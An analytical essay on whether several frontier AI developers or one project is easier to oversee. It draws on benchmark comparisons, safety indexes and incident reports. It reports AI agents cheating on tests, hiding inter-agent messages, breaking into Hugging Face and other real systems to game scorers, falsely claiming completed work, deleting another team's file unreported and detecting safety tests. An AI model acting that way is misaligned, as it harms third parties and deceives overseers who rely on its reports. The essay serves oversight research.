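# Several frontier AI developers or one: which is easier to oversee?

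## What is being compared when people argue for one AI project or several?

Frontier developers are organisations that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Several exist and none controls the others, which is called plurality. Consolidation would merge their work into one private, national or international project. Both sides of the argument usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Much of the debate is about who gets there first. A narrower part is about oversight, specifically whether an overseer (a regulator, a legislature, a court, a board or the public) can judge and restrain several developers more easily than one.

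### Who the frontier developers are

The number of frontier developers depends on how close to the top a developer must be to count. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models of their own. A stricter standard leaves only Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models took the top five places when the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked models on 27 October by a weighted average of nine tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50. Google looks closer on the index kept by the research group Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that Gemini 4 Argon had drawn level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on that index, while Claude Opus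 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place. The order changes from month to month, and no model led on all nine of Artificial Analysis's tests, with six different models coming first on at least one.

China has many more developers. Gul's list includes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, and even the food-delivery company Meituan released a competitive model in June 2026. Chinese models are some months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI measured an average gap of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. In the October ranking, the best Chinese entry, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12 points below the leader but came first on one of the nine tests.

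In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) warn against treating that gap as the amount of time America could lose without falling behind. Part of China's capability comes from American sources, including smuggled chips and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If American companies slowed down, the gap would therefore not stay the size it is when they work at full speed.

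### Why an overseer knows less than the developer

Some of the overseer's ignorance is due to commercial secrecy. Policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test for and monitor emerging risks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards. In other industries, governments have powers to overcome secrecy, such as inspecting drug companies' factories and demanding firms' accounts for tax purposes. But those powers follow from an earlier decision about what firms must do, as *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out, and governments were still unsure whether and how to regulate AI. Even a right to inspect firms has limits, since banks learned to game their supervisors' stress tests.

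Systems that a company uses only in-house are harder still to oversee. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. A duty to hand over model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request achieves little if the regulator does not know which companies to ask. New York's statute partly fixes this by requiring large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years, which gives the state a register of them. California's SB 53 creates no such register.

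Sometimes the developer itself is late to find out what its AI systems have done. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how, between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) at OpenAI got round network restrictions during internal training and tests. They broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. An outsider who relied on OpenAI's own account could hardly have known sooner.

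*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) distinguishes what a company hides from what an overseer could not understand even with full access. Disclosure would solve only the first problem. A nuclear inspector can count centrifuges and measure isotope ratios, but nobody has an equivalent measure of alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. A capable enough model may also game the tests meant to measure its alignment.

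The law of requisite variety, from cybernetics (the study of control in machines and organisms), is a general statement of the overseer's difficulty. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the field's founders, formulated it in the 1950s. Under this law, a regulator can hold a system steady only if it has at least as many different responses as there are disturbances to counter. In the simplest case, a regulator with two responses to eight kinds of disturbance cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below four.

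But a response is no use to a regulator who cannot tell which disturbance has occurred. An overseer who hears about a model only from its maker can react only to the failures that the maker has noticed and chosen to report, so every other source of knowledge adds to what the overseer can do. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, for example, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Ashby's law does not show that rival companies are the best source of such knowledge, and a large, well-paid inspectorate might do as well if a government were willing to build one.

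### What each side claims

The case for having several developers starts from that shortage of knowledge. An overseer can compare several developers, and has reason to doubt one company's claim that a precaution is impractical if a rival has already adopted it. Employees who object to their company's conduct can leave and speak out without giving up their profession. Rivals also have the skill and motive to catch each other's errors, for instance through cross-evaluation, in which one developer runs its own safety tests on another's models. They might also find a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition that someone has deliberately put into an AI system to make it serve one person or group. But rivals may miss common-cause errors, in which developers who share methods, data, staff or assumptions all make the same mistake and none is in a position to notice it.

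Advocates of consolidation argue that a single project would face less race pressure, which is the incentive to spend less on safety to avoid falling behind a rival. They also argue that having one project would leave fewer targets for anyone trying to steal model weights. Their third argument is that a technology this powerful should be controlled by citizens and their governments rather than by shareholders.

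These claims are hard to weigh against each other. Researchers at the think tank Forethought made a careful early attempt in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They concluded that a single project would probably reduce racing among Western companies and probably concentrate power, though the size of these effects was unclear. They could not tell whether it would reduce racing with China or make theft less likely, since a single project is also a more tempting target. They also noted that competition can produce a race to the top, in which companies compete to look safer or more trustworthy than their rivals. Their best guess was that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they were very uncertain.

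### The range of arrangements

The debate over one AI project or several involves at least six options. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, which is useful for telling these options apart. Knowing who owns a project is not enough to know who has the authority to stop it.

| Arrangement | Who builds | Who owns | Who can say stop |
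|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated rivals | Each company | Private investors | Each company, for its own work only |
| Regulated rivals | Each company | Private investors | Each company; regulators and courts, within the law and their own borders |
| Rivals with a shared safety body | Each company | Private investors | As above, plus the shared body if it holds a veto over large training runs |
| One shared training project serving many companies | The project trains the base models; companies adapt and sell them | Public, private or mixed owners for the project; private investors for the companies | The project's governing body, for training; each company, for its own products |
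| National project | A state laboratory, or contractors under state direction | The state, wholly or in part | The government; the legislature and courts, as far as they can see inside |
| International project | A joint laboratory | The member states | The members, by whatever voting rule they have agreed |

In December 2026 the American companies are roughly in the second row, and their rules mostly concern disclosure. SB 53, for example, sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports. Outside evaluators are gaining more access. In September Anthropic committed to giving third parties permanent employee-level access, and OpenAI promised the same first step. An evaluator with this access is called an embedded assessor. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, however, that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

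In its note, Forethought presents both middle arrangements as ways to avoid the worst of either extreme. In one, developers stay separate but need a central body's approval before they train significantly more capable AI. In the other, a single project does only the pre-training (the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data) and the safety testing. It must then share models close to the best available with many companies, which fine-tune them and compete for customers. This keeps competition in products but removes it from pre-training, where the race is usually thought to be most dangerous. It is less clear whether the overseer would keep its sources of knowledge, because those companies would know little about how the project had trained the models.

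The last two rows each cover a range of arrangements. Nationalisation, in which a state takes ownership or binding control of AI developers, is one route to a national project. The best-known international model is a CERN-style project, a laboratory that countries fund and govern jointly, named after the European physics centre near Geneva.

The last column lists only formal powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", and by that standard most of these powers are still claims.

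### Number, ownership and pace

People who argue for one AI project or several tend to treat three separate questions as one: how many projects there should be, who should own them and how fast they should go.

The relevant count for oversight is the number of developers within a given overseer's reach. Forethought's question concerned only Western projects. If every American frontier developer merged tomorrow, the Chinese ones would carry on, so there would still be several developers worldwide, but an American regulator would no longer have rivals to summon, inspect and play off against one another. Forethought also judged that the difference between a good and a bad version of either option seemed much larger than the difference between the options.

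Ownership can change without changing the number of AI projects. A single project could be a private monopoly, and a state could own two laboratories that compete. Governments can also become deeply involved through defence contracts and public-private partnerships, without merging any projects. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) objects to leaving AI "in the hands of oligarchs". This objection is about who owns the companies, and it gives no particular reason to think that one state-owned developer would be easier to oversee than three.

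The pace of development is also a separate question from the number of projects. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines agreements that cap the computing power used to train a model, and such a cap could apply to one project or ten. It would slow progress without stopping it, since better data and algorithms would keep improving models under the limit. Companies could also slow down together while staying separate, as tilmanr and Schaeffer discuss in the case of American developers pacing themselves without a deal with China. A single project could also move quickly. Forethought expected that pooling all Western chips might speed up development, perhaps gaining a lead that could later allow a pause, although bureaucracy and lost innovation would slow development down.

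The three questions affect one another. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a mathematical model with a critical market size. Below that size, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI; above it, they race even though the expected value of getting there is negative. The number of developers drives the pace in this model, which is a point in favour of having fewer of them. But consolidation is only one of the remedies the economists consider, alongside limits on resources, ways for firms to commit themselves in advance, and a cautious public competitor. They find that these policies help in some environments but not all. Showing that the race is dangerous therefore supports slowing it, but doesn't establish that merging developers is the best way to do so.

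### From theory to policy

In 2023 mostly researchers discussed this question, and some were already publishing proposals to limit frontier development. By late 2024 people were discussing a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and Forethought observed that hardly anyone had analysed whether centralising was a good idea. In 2026 the argument reached governments and the companies themselves. In June the think tank R Street published Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, which argued against state control or ownership. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described AI executives and researchers urging governments and rivals to impose restraint across the field. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese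 won't pause." Later that month Gibbons argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy, and by the end of October Ackerman was calling for outright nationalisation. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was sceptical of the companies' pleas, pointing out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in several states.

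## What can an overseer learn by comparing developers?

An overseer who learns that one company's AI agents cheated in half of their test runs cannot easily tell why. The company may have trained its agents carelessly, or nobody may yet know how to get an AI system to do those tasks honestly. Rivals' results on the same tasks help to distinguish these explanations. If rivals' agents hardly ever cheat, the tasks can clearly be done honestly, and the company needs to explain why its agents cheated so often. Economists call regulation by this sort of comparison yardstick competition.

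### How rivals make a test score easier to interpret

A simple model of a developer's score on a safety test is

x = d + s + e

where x is the score, d is the effect of difficulties that all developers face, s is the developer's own quality and e is noise, such as chance variation between runs. The overseer sees x but wants to know s.

With only one developer, the overseer has to treat x as an estimate of s, and the estimate is off by d + e. Suppose instead that there are n developers and the overseer already knows the quality of the other n − 1. Subtracting each rival's quality from its score leaves d plus that rival's noise. The overseer averages these remainders and subtracts the average from x. This cancels the shared difficulty, so the estimate is off only by the developer's own noise minus the average noise of its rivals. Both estimates include the developer's own noise, so comparison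 is more accurate when var(d) is greater than var(e)/(n − 1), where var is the variance (the standard deviation squared).

Suppose d has a standard deviation of 10 points and e has a standard deviation of 5. If the overseer assesses one developer alone, the typical error is the square root of 100 + 25, or about 11.2 points. Comparing that developer with one rival reduces the error to 7.1 points, and comparing it with four rivals reduces it to 5.6. Adding more rivals can't bring the error below 5, because the developer's own noise, e, remains.

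But overseers seldom know how good the rivals are. If they just subtract the rivals' average score, differences in the rivals' quality become another source of error. The last column of the table assumes that quality also varies between developers, with a standard deviation of 10.

| Number of rivals | Typical error if the overseer knows the rivals' quality | Typical error if it does not |
|---|---|---|
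| 0 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 12.2 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 7.5 |

Adding a single rival of unknown quality makes this crude estimate worse, because the overseer can't tell whether one company is good or the other is bad. A better method would give the rival's score less weight and still gain a little from it. But with these numbers, an overseer needs at least three developers before simple comparison works better than looking at one developer alone. The overseer would therefore lose a good deal if a merger left only two, even though some competition would survive.

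### What the subtraction hides

An overseer can rank developers by comparing them, but cannot tell from the comparison whether the best of them is good enough. Subtracting the average removes everything the developers have in common, including their shared failings. Scores of 20, 25 and 30 out of 100 differ from one another by exactly as much as scores of 80, 85 and 90.

Models from different developers often share failings. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). An overseer who ranked those models against each other would still have placed one first.

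NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, found something similar in a more ordinary task. They asked 12 frontier agents to review collections of code or text documents, then checked the agents' reports against records of which files they had opened. In two-thirds of runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs it did not tell the user. Every model did this. In runs with such false reports, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file.

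The researchers did not need to compare rival developers to see any of this, because they knew beforehand what a good result looked like. For example, an agent that has to review every file should open every file. An overseer needs a fixed standard like this to catch errors that several developers make for the same reason, and for many questions about alignment nobody has one yet.

### Comparing models: the Frontier Hazard Tracker

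Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched on 1 December 2026, is close to what the formula requires. One tester runs the same tests on models from many developers and publishes every result. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks tests 20 models in 25 scenarios for reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task.

The scenarios in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) are spread over 11 environments, and the testers repeat each variant five times. In one scenario, the agent must free up space in a shared store of software files. An agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

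OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 models in between 8.0% and 19.5%. The four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, cheated in between 16.6% and 44.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

GPT-6.2 Astra's result shows that these scenarios don't lead every agent to cheat, which an overseer couldn't have known from Grok 4.7's result alone. One developer's success is enough to show that a low cheating rate is achievable, so the overseer doesn't need the rivals' average for this purpose.

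Smaller gaps are less reliable. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so chance could explain part of its lead over Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%), but not any of its lead over Grok 4.7.

Cheating rates also varied widely between models from the same company, so an overseer who concluded from one model that a whole company was careless could easily be wrong. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and its Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, over three times as often as Opus 5.5. This variation weakens the case for having several developers a little, because someone who saw only Google's models would still have learned that a rate of 8% was possible, though not that 0.8% was.

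The ranking changes on another of the tracker's tests, which covers indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Two Gemini 4 models did best, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of a TechCrunch report. Attackers who tried 15 different attacks had a 2.3% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Argon and a 94.3% chance of breaking Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google does better on this hazard and OpenAI on the other, so an overseer can ask each company why its rival does better.

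### Comparing companies: the AI Safety Index

Testing finished models reveals little about how a company decides what to release or how it treats staff who object. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to compare companies on those practices. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a survey sent to each company. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew about, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the domains, using the American scale where an A is worth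 4 and an F is worth 0. Here are the overall results beside those of a year before, from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D− (0.87) |
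| xAI | D (1.23) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) |

The reviewers graded companies against absolute standards instead of against one another, which is why even the top company got a C+. In existential safety, which covers preparations for AGI, the highest grade was a D+ and six of the nine companies failed. A ranking would have shown that Anthropic and OpenAI were in the lead, but not how far they fell short of the standards.

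The Index depends mostly on what companies choose to publish, and having more companies to compare would not fix that. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also cannot check companies' claims, and it could not assess what they spend on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it. In the formula, x therefore includes a company's willingness to share information as well as its quality. Subtracting the average doesn't remove that, because some companies are much more willing than others. xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh between the last two editions, and some of that drop may be because it failed to answer the survey for the first time.

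### Do developers respond to being ranked?

The people who publish these comparisons hope to change how developers behave. The Future of Life Institute wants the Index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", and Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch he hoped the tracker would lead to a race to the top.

So far there is little sign that public comparisons lead developers to improve. The tracker is too new to have had much effect. In the year between the two sets of Index grades, Anthropic's score hardly moved, five others rose by between 0.10 and 0.26 points, and xAI's fell by 0.58. Changes of a fifth of a point may not mean much, because the indicators and the panel also change from time to time. None of the key findings in the 2026 edition links an improvement to an earlier grade. Five companies did publish or update fuller safety frameworks, but approaching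 legal deadlines in America and Europe seem a likelier reason than the grades.

The four highest-ranked companies weakened or dropped an important safety pledge while the institute was grading them. Anthropic had promised to pause development by itself if its models crossed certain thresholds without adequate safeguards. Under its newest policy, it would consider pausing only if competitors did the same, as Sabina Nong, who led the Index's research, explained to Krishan (2026) in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. OpenAI added similar conditions, while Google DeepMind and Meta dropped their pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

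The Index has at least led developers to disclose information. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered its 35-question survey on topics such as whistleblowing policies and outside testing before release, and the Future of Life Institute published their answers in full. The closest thing to a real change in conduct was Anthropic's search of its own transcripts, which was prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of an incident rather than by a ranking. This is useful evidence for having several developers, but it doesn't show that grades and rankings make developers behave better.

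### How a comparison can mislead

A developer that knows what is in a test can train a model to pass it without making the model any safer. To prevent this, Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. It also holds public contests in which people invent new attacks without knowing which model they are attacking. In the November contest, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra succeeded 0.3% of the time, compared with 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

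Keeping a test secret helps less when a model can recognise a test it has never seen. OpenAI has said that newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to the news digest AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*. Comparing models would not reveal this if they all did it to the same extent, and if some do it better than others, those models will rank higher than they deserve.

Differences in test conditions can also be larger than differences between developers. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the passes under ordinary conditions. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs, respectively. These percentages do not all count the same thing, but the gap is still large. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when Kouremetis changed the instructions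 to list the forbidden behaviours and warn that cheating meant automatic failure.

An overseer therefore learns little by comparing developers' published rates if each company ran its own test with its own instructions. Someone has to test all the models in the same way. Any effect the conditions have on every model alike then becomes part of d and drops out. Even then, the order of the models under one set of instructions may not hold under another, since stricter instructions made four of Kouremetis's models cheat more. A careful tester would try several sets.

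The tester's own interests matter too. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but Faisal points out that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A publicly funded overseer could run the same tests without needing the developers as customers.

Rivals can also settle on a low standard without conspiring. The pause pledges are one example, and military work is another. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military work, and all reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Someone who compared only those four companies in 2026 would find that none of them stood out. The Index's reviewers noticed both changes because they could compare the companies with their own earlier promises.

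A single project would have no rivals whose lower standards it might copy. It could still lower its own for other reasons, such as a deadline or a political order, and no other developer could show that the higher standard was workable. I would not expect either arrangement to maintain standards unless an overseer can set a minimum.

### What could an overseer compare a single project with?

Without a rival, the easiest comparison is with the project's own past results. Anthropic's improvement from 14.1% to 4.1% is visible without any other company's results. But subtracting last year's score from this year's removes whatever stayed the same, including lasting carelessness, so a project that had always been sloppy would show no change and might look sound. The difficulty of the problem, d, also changes as models become more capable, so it would not cancel out as neatly as it does between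 rivals working at the same time.

Parallel teams inside the project would deal with that last difficulty, because they would face the same problem in the same year. But they would probably share managers, data and methods, and so have more failings in common, which comparing them would not reveal. The project's leaders would also control what each team told the overseer. A legislature could require the teams to work apart and report separately, perhaps with embedded assessors to check that they did. Stricter separation would make the single project more like several developers with one owner.

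Foreign projects would be more independent. If America merged its developers, its overseers could still test Chinese models, and they could test open-weight ones without their makers' permission. InternetUA lists models from Z.ai and Moonshot among those that Gray Swan tested. But Chinese models trail the American frontier, so they may not yet show the problems that appear in the most capable models. Chinese developers' internal practices are harder to observe than their models' behaviour. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not answer the Index's survey, and no American regulator could make them. The comparison would also require running the same tests on the American project's models, which the government might not allow if it treated them as military secrets.

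## Do rivals catch errors that a developer misses?

An overseer who compares developers will see only the faults that somebody has thought to test for. Rival developers could also look for faults that nobody has reported. Their staff know how frontier models fail, and the companies gain customers when a competitor's product looks worse. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a cooperative version of this in June and July 2025, when they evaluated each other's public models and published the results.

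### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their own models so the tests could run. Apart from that, OpenAI had much the same access to Claude as a paying customer has.

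OpenAI (2025) ran four groups of tests. In one, Claude kept to its operator's instructions about as well as o3, or slightly better, when a user tried to talk it out of them. It did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. On tests for scheming, in which a model might deceive people to reach a goal, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, and Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on than off.

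The fourth group of tests measured hallucination, or how often the models invented facts, when they could not look anything up. Claude refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but invented more. OpenAI thought the refusals showed that Claude could often tell when it was unsure, but that refusing so often made it less useful. A developer that valued caution above all might have seen no problem in the same figures.

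Anthropic published its half of the exchange as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. It found no extreme misalignment in any of the models, and o3 behaved better than Anthropic's own Opus 4 on most measures. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely than comparable Claude models to help with misuse. In simulations, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sometimes gave detailed help to users planning terrorist attacks.

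Both companies published results that favoured the other, which is some evidence that rivals can test each other fairly. Their tests were not ideal for this, though. OpenAI's staff had written some of the prompts while attacking OpenAI's own models, then reused them unchanged on Claude, so Claude's good scores on those prompts may only mean that it has different weaknesses. In one jailbreak test, Claude looked worse than o3 until OpenAI corrected the automatic grader's mistakes, after which the two were about level.

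### Was any of it news to the developers?

By OpenAI's account, Anthropic caught little that OpenAI had missed. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic had identified "generally align with our own active research priorities". It gave misuse, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as examples, and said GPT-5, released before the results came out, had improved on all three.

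OpenAI's remark is hard to check, and any company would rather say that it already knew about a problem. The remark is also quite vague, since a company can be working on misuse in general without knowing that a particular model will help plan an attack if asked in a particular way. OpenAI did credit Anthropic with testing some areas that OpenAI's own researchers had paid less attention to, such as how models behave when they come across wrongdoing.

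A regulator could easily measure how much a rival adds if each developer gave it, before the tests begin, a sealed list of the flaws it already knows about in its own models. Any flaw the rival found that was not on the list would be new to the developer.

An overseer can learn from a cross-evaluation even if the developers don't. Before this one, an outsider who wanted to know how readily GPT-4.1 helped with misuse had to rely heavily on OpenAI's own tests. Afterwards, they also had results from a rival with no reason to flatter OpenAI. Results were more convincing when both companies reached them. For example, VentureBeat noted that both had found reasoning models better than general chat models at resisting abuse.

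But the two companies tested only models that customers could already use. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind the worst known incident of 2026, so no rival had a chance to test it.

### Who noticed the break-in at Hugging Face?

Between 10 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during tests of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to 12 May, when an agent in training left a message for other agents in a place OpenAI had not intended for communication. In late May one of OpenAI's teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security staff who dealt with it didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, and testing resumed within days.

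Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion. When the company published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose AI was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On 19 July, 68 days after the first message between agents, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its own systems. Its investigators connected that activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

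OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The alert of 19 July fits that description, but it came three days after Hugging Face had gone public. On its own, the first statement made OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was.

Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in but not who, while OpenAI had records that would identify the intruder but had not yet understood them. The alert might eventually have led OpenAI to work out what had happened, but Hugging Face's earlier description of an attack by AI agents must have helped.

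Outside researchers then improved on OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI had first said that the agents broke in to get the answers to their test. At its request, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, examined the events of 7 to 13 July using about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They counted 1,200 agents that had used the improvised message board, 700 of which had joined the attack. METR and Redwood told Forlini that these agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass off their answers as honest work. Covering up cheating is a separate concern from the cheating itself. By August, OpenAI's account also described agents that already had their answers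 and were trying to satisfy the scorer.

### Investigating one developer's AI with another's

Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried frontier models from commercial providers, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack material, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. Fortune (2026) reported that the Chinese developer Z.ai made GLM-5.2, and that a leading American company made one of the models whose safeguards had blocked the work. With GLM-5.2, Hugging Face finished the analysis in hours instead of the days it would normally have taken.

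This benefit of having several developers has little to do with rivalry. Z.ai had made a model with different restrictions, and Hugging Face could use it without asking anyone, but Z.ai had not set out to catch OpenAI. If there had been only one AI project in the world, Hugging Face would have had to ask that project for help investigating agents that turned out to be the project's own.

A single project could reduce this problem by approving trusted investigators in advance, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face after the attack. But the project would still decide whom to trust, and it might be slow to approve anyone investigating it. The American companies' safeguards exist because a model that will help any investigator will also help attackers. Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against those safeguards.

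### What other developers found when they searched

Anthropic began to review its own hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the next day staff had found six test runs in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that ran the test environment. Neither company had known about the break-ins, and nor had the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach before it published.

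Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular then informed other developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that two outside testing partners had identified further incidents involving its models. Three days later, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) listed Meta among the companies whose models had broken into outside organisations while Irregular was testing them. Google confirmed three incidents of its own on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* uncovered them. In Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), an Irregular spokesperson said these involved the same security issues as the other companies' incidents.

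This sequence is the best evidence in the affair for having several developers. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records, and that search alone seems to have been enough to expose a fault that also affected three other companies' tests, including some of OpenAI's.

It is also a clear case of a common-cause error. Four competitors used the same contractor, and none of them noticed that its tests were connected to the internet. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argued that people had mistaken one supplier's problem for four separate breakouts. Constantin dated all the incidents to May, but Anthropic's began earlier, and the first of them went unnoticed for about seven months. The seven weeks in the title are how long it took all four companies to go public. Google evidently did not hurry to report its own accident after learning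 about a rival's.

Blaming the supplier explains how the models got online but not what they did there. Anthropic at first took a similar view to Constantin's, describing its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it withdrew much of that in a later assessment. Its researchers reran parts of the most worrying transcript, in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded harmful code to a public software library. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was beyond doubt. Anthropic concluded that the model had acted recklessly and that its reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as a simulation.

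Anthropic's first search had also missed an incident from January 2026. Staff found it in August while preparing transcripts for METR to examine. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Anthropic also built new safety tests, one based partly on what had happened at OpenAI. Rivals can therefore learn from one another's incident reports without formally exchanging tests.

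### Did rivals do the catching?

Hugging Face is not a frontier developer, and it noticed the intrusion because it was the victim. The table lists who found what over the following months.

| Discovery | Who made it | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Its own monitoring |
| OpenAI's agents were responsible | OpenAI | A security alert, three days after Hugging Face went public |
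| Irregular's tests were connected to the internet | Anthropic | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored | METR and Redwood Research | A request from OpenAI |
| Claude had been involved in a fourth incident | Anthropic | Preparing transcripts for METR |

No frontier developer in these cases examined a rival's system and found a fault that the rival had missed. Rivals mattered only in the row about Irregular's tests. The other discoveries came from a victim, independent researchers, or a developer studying its own logs.

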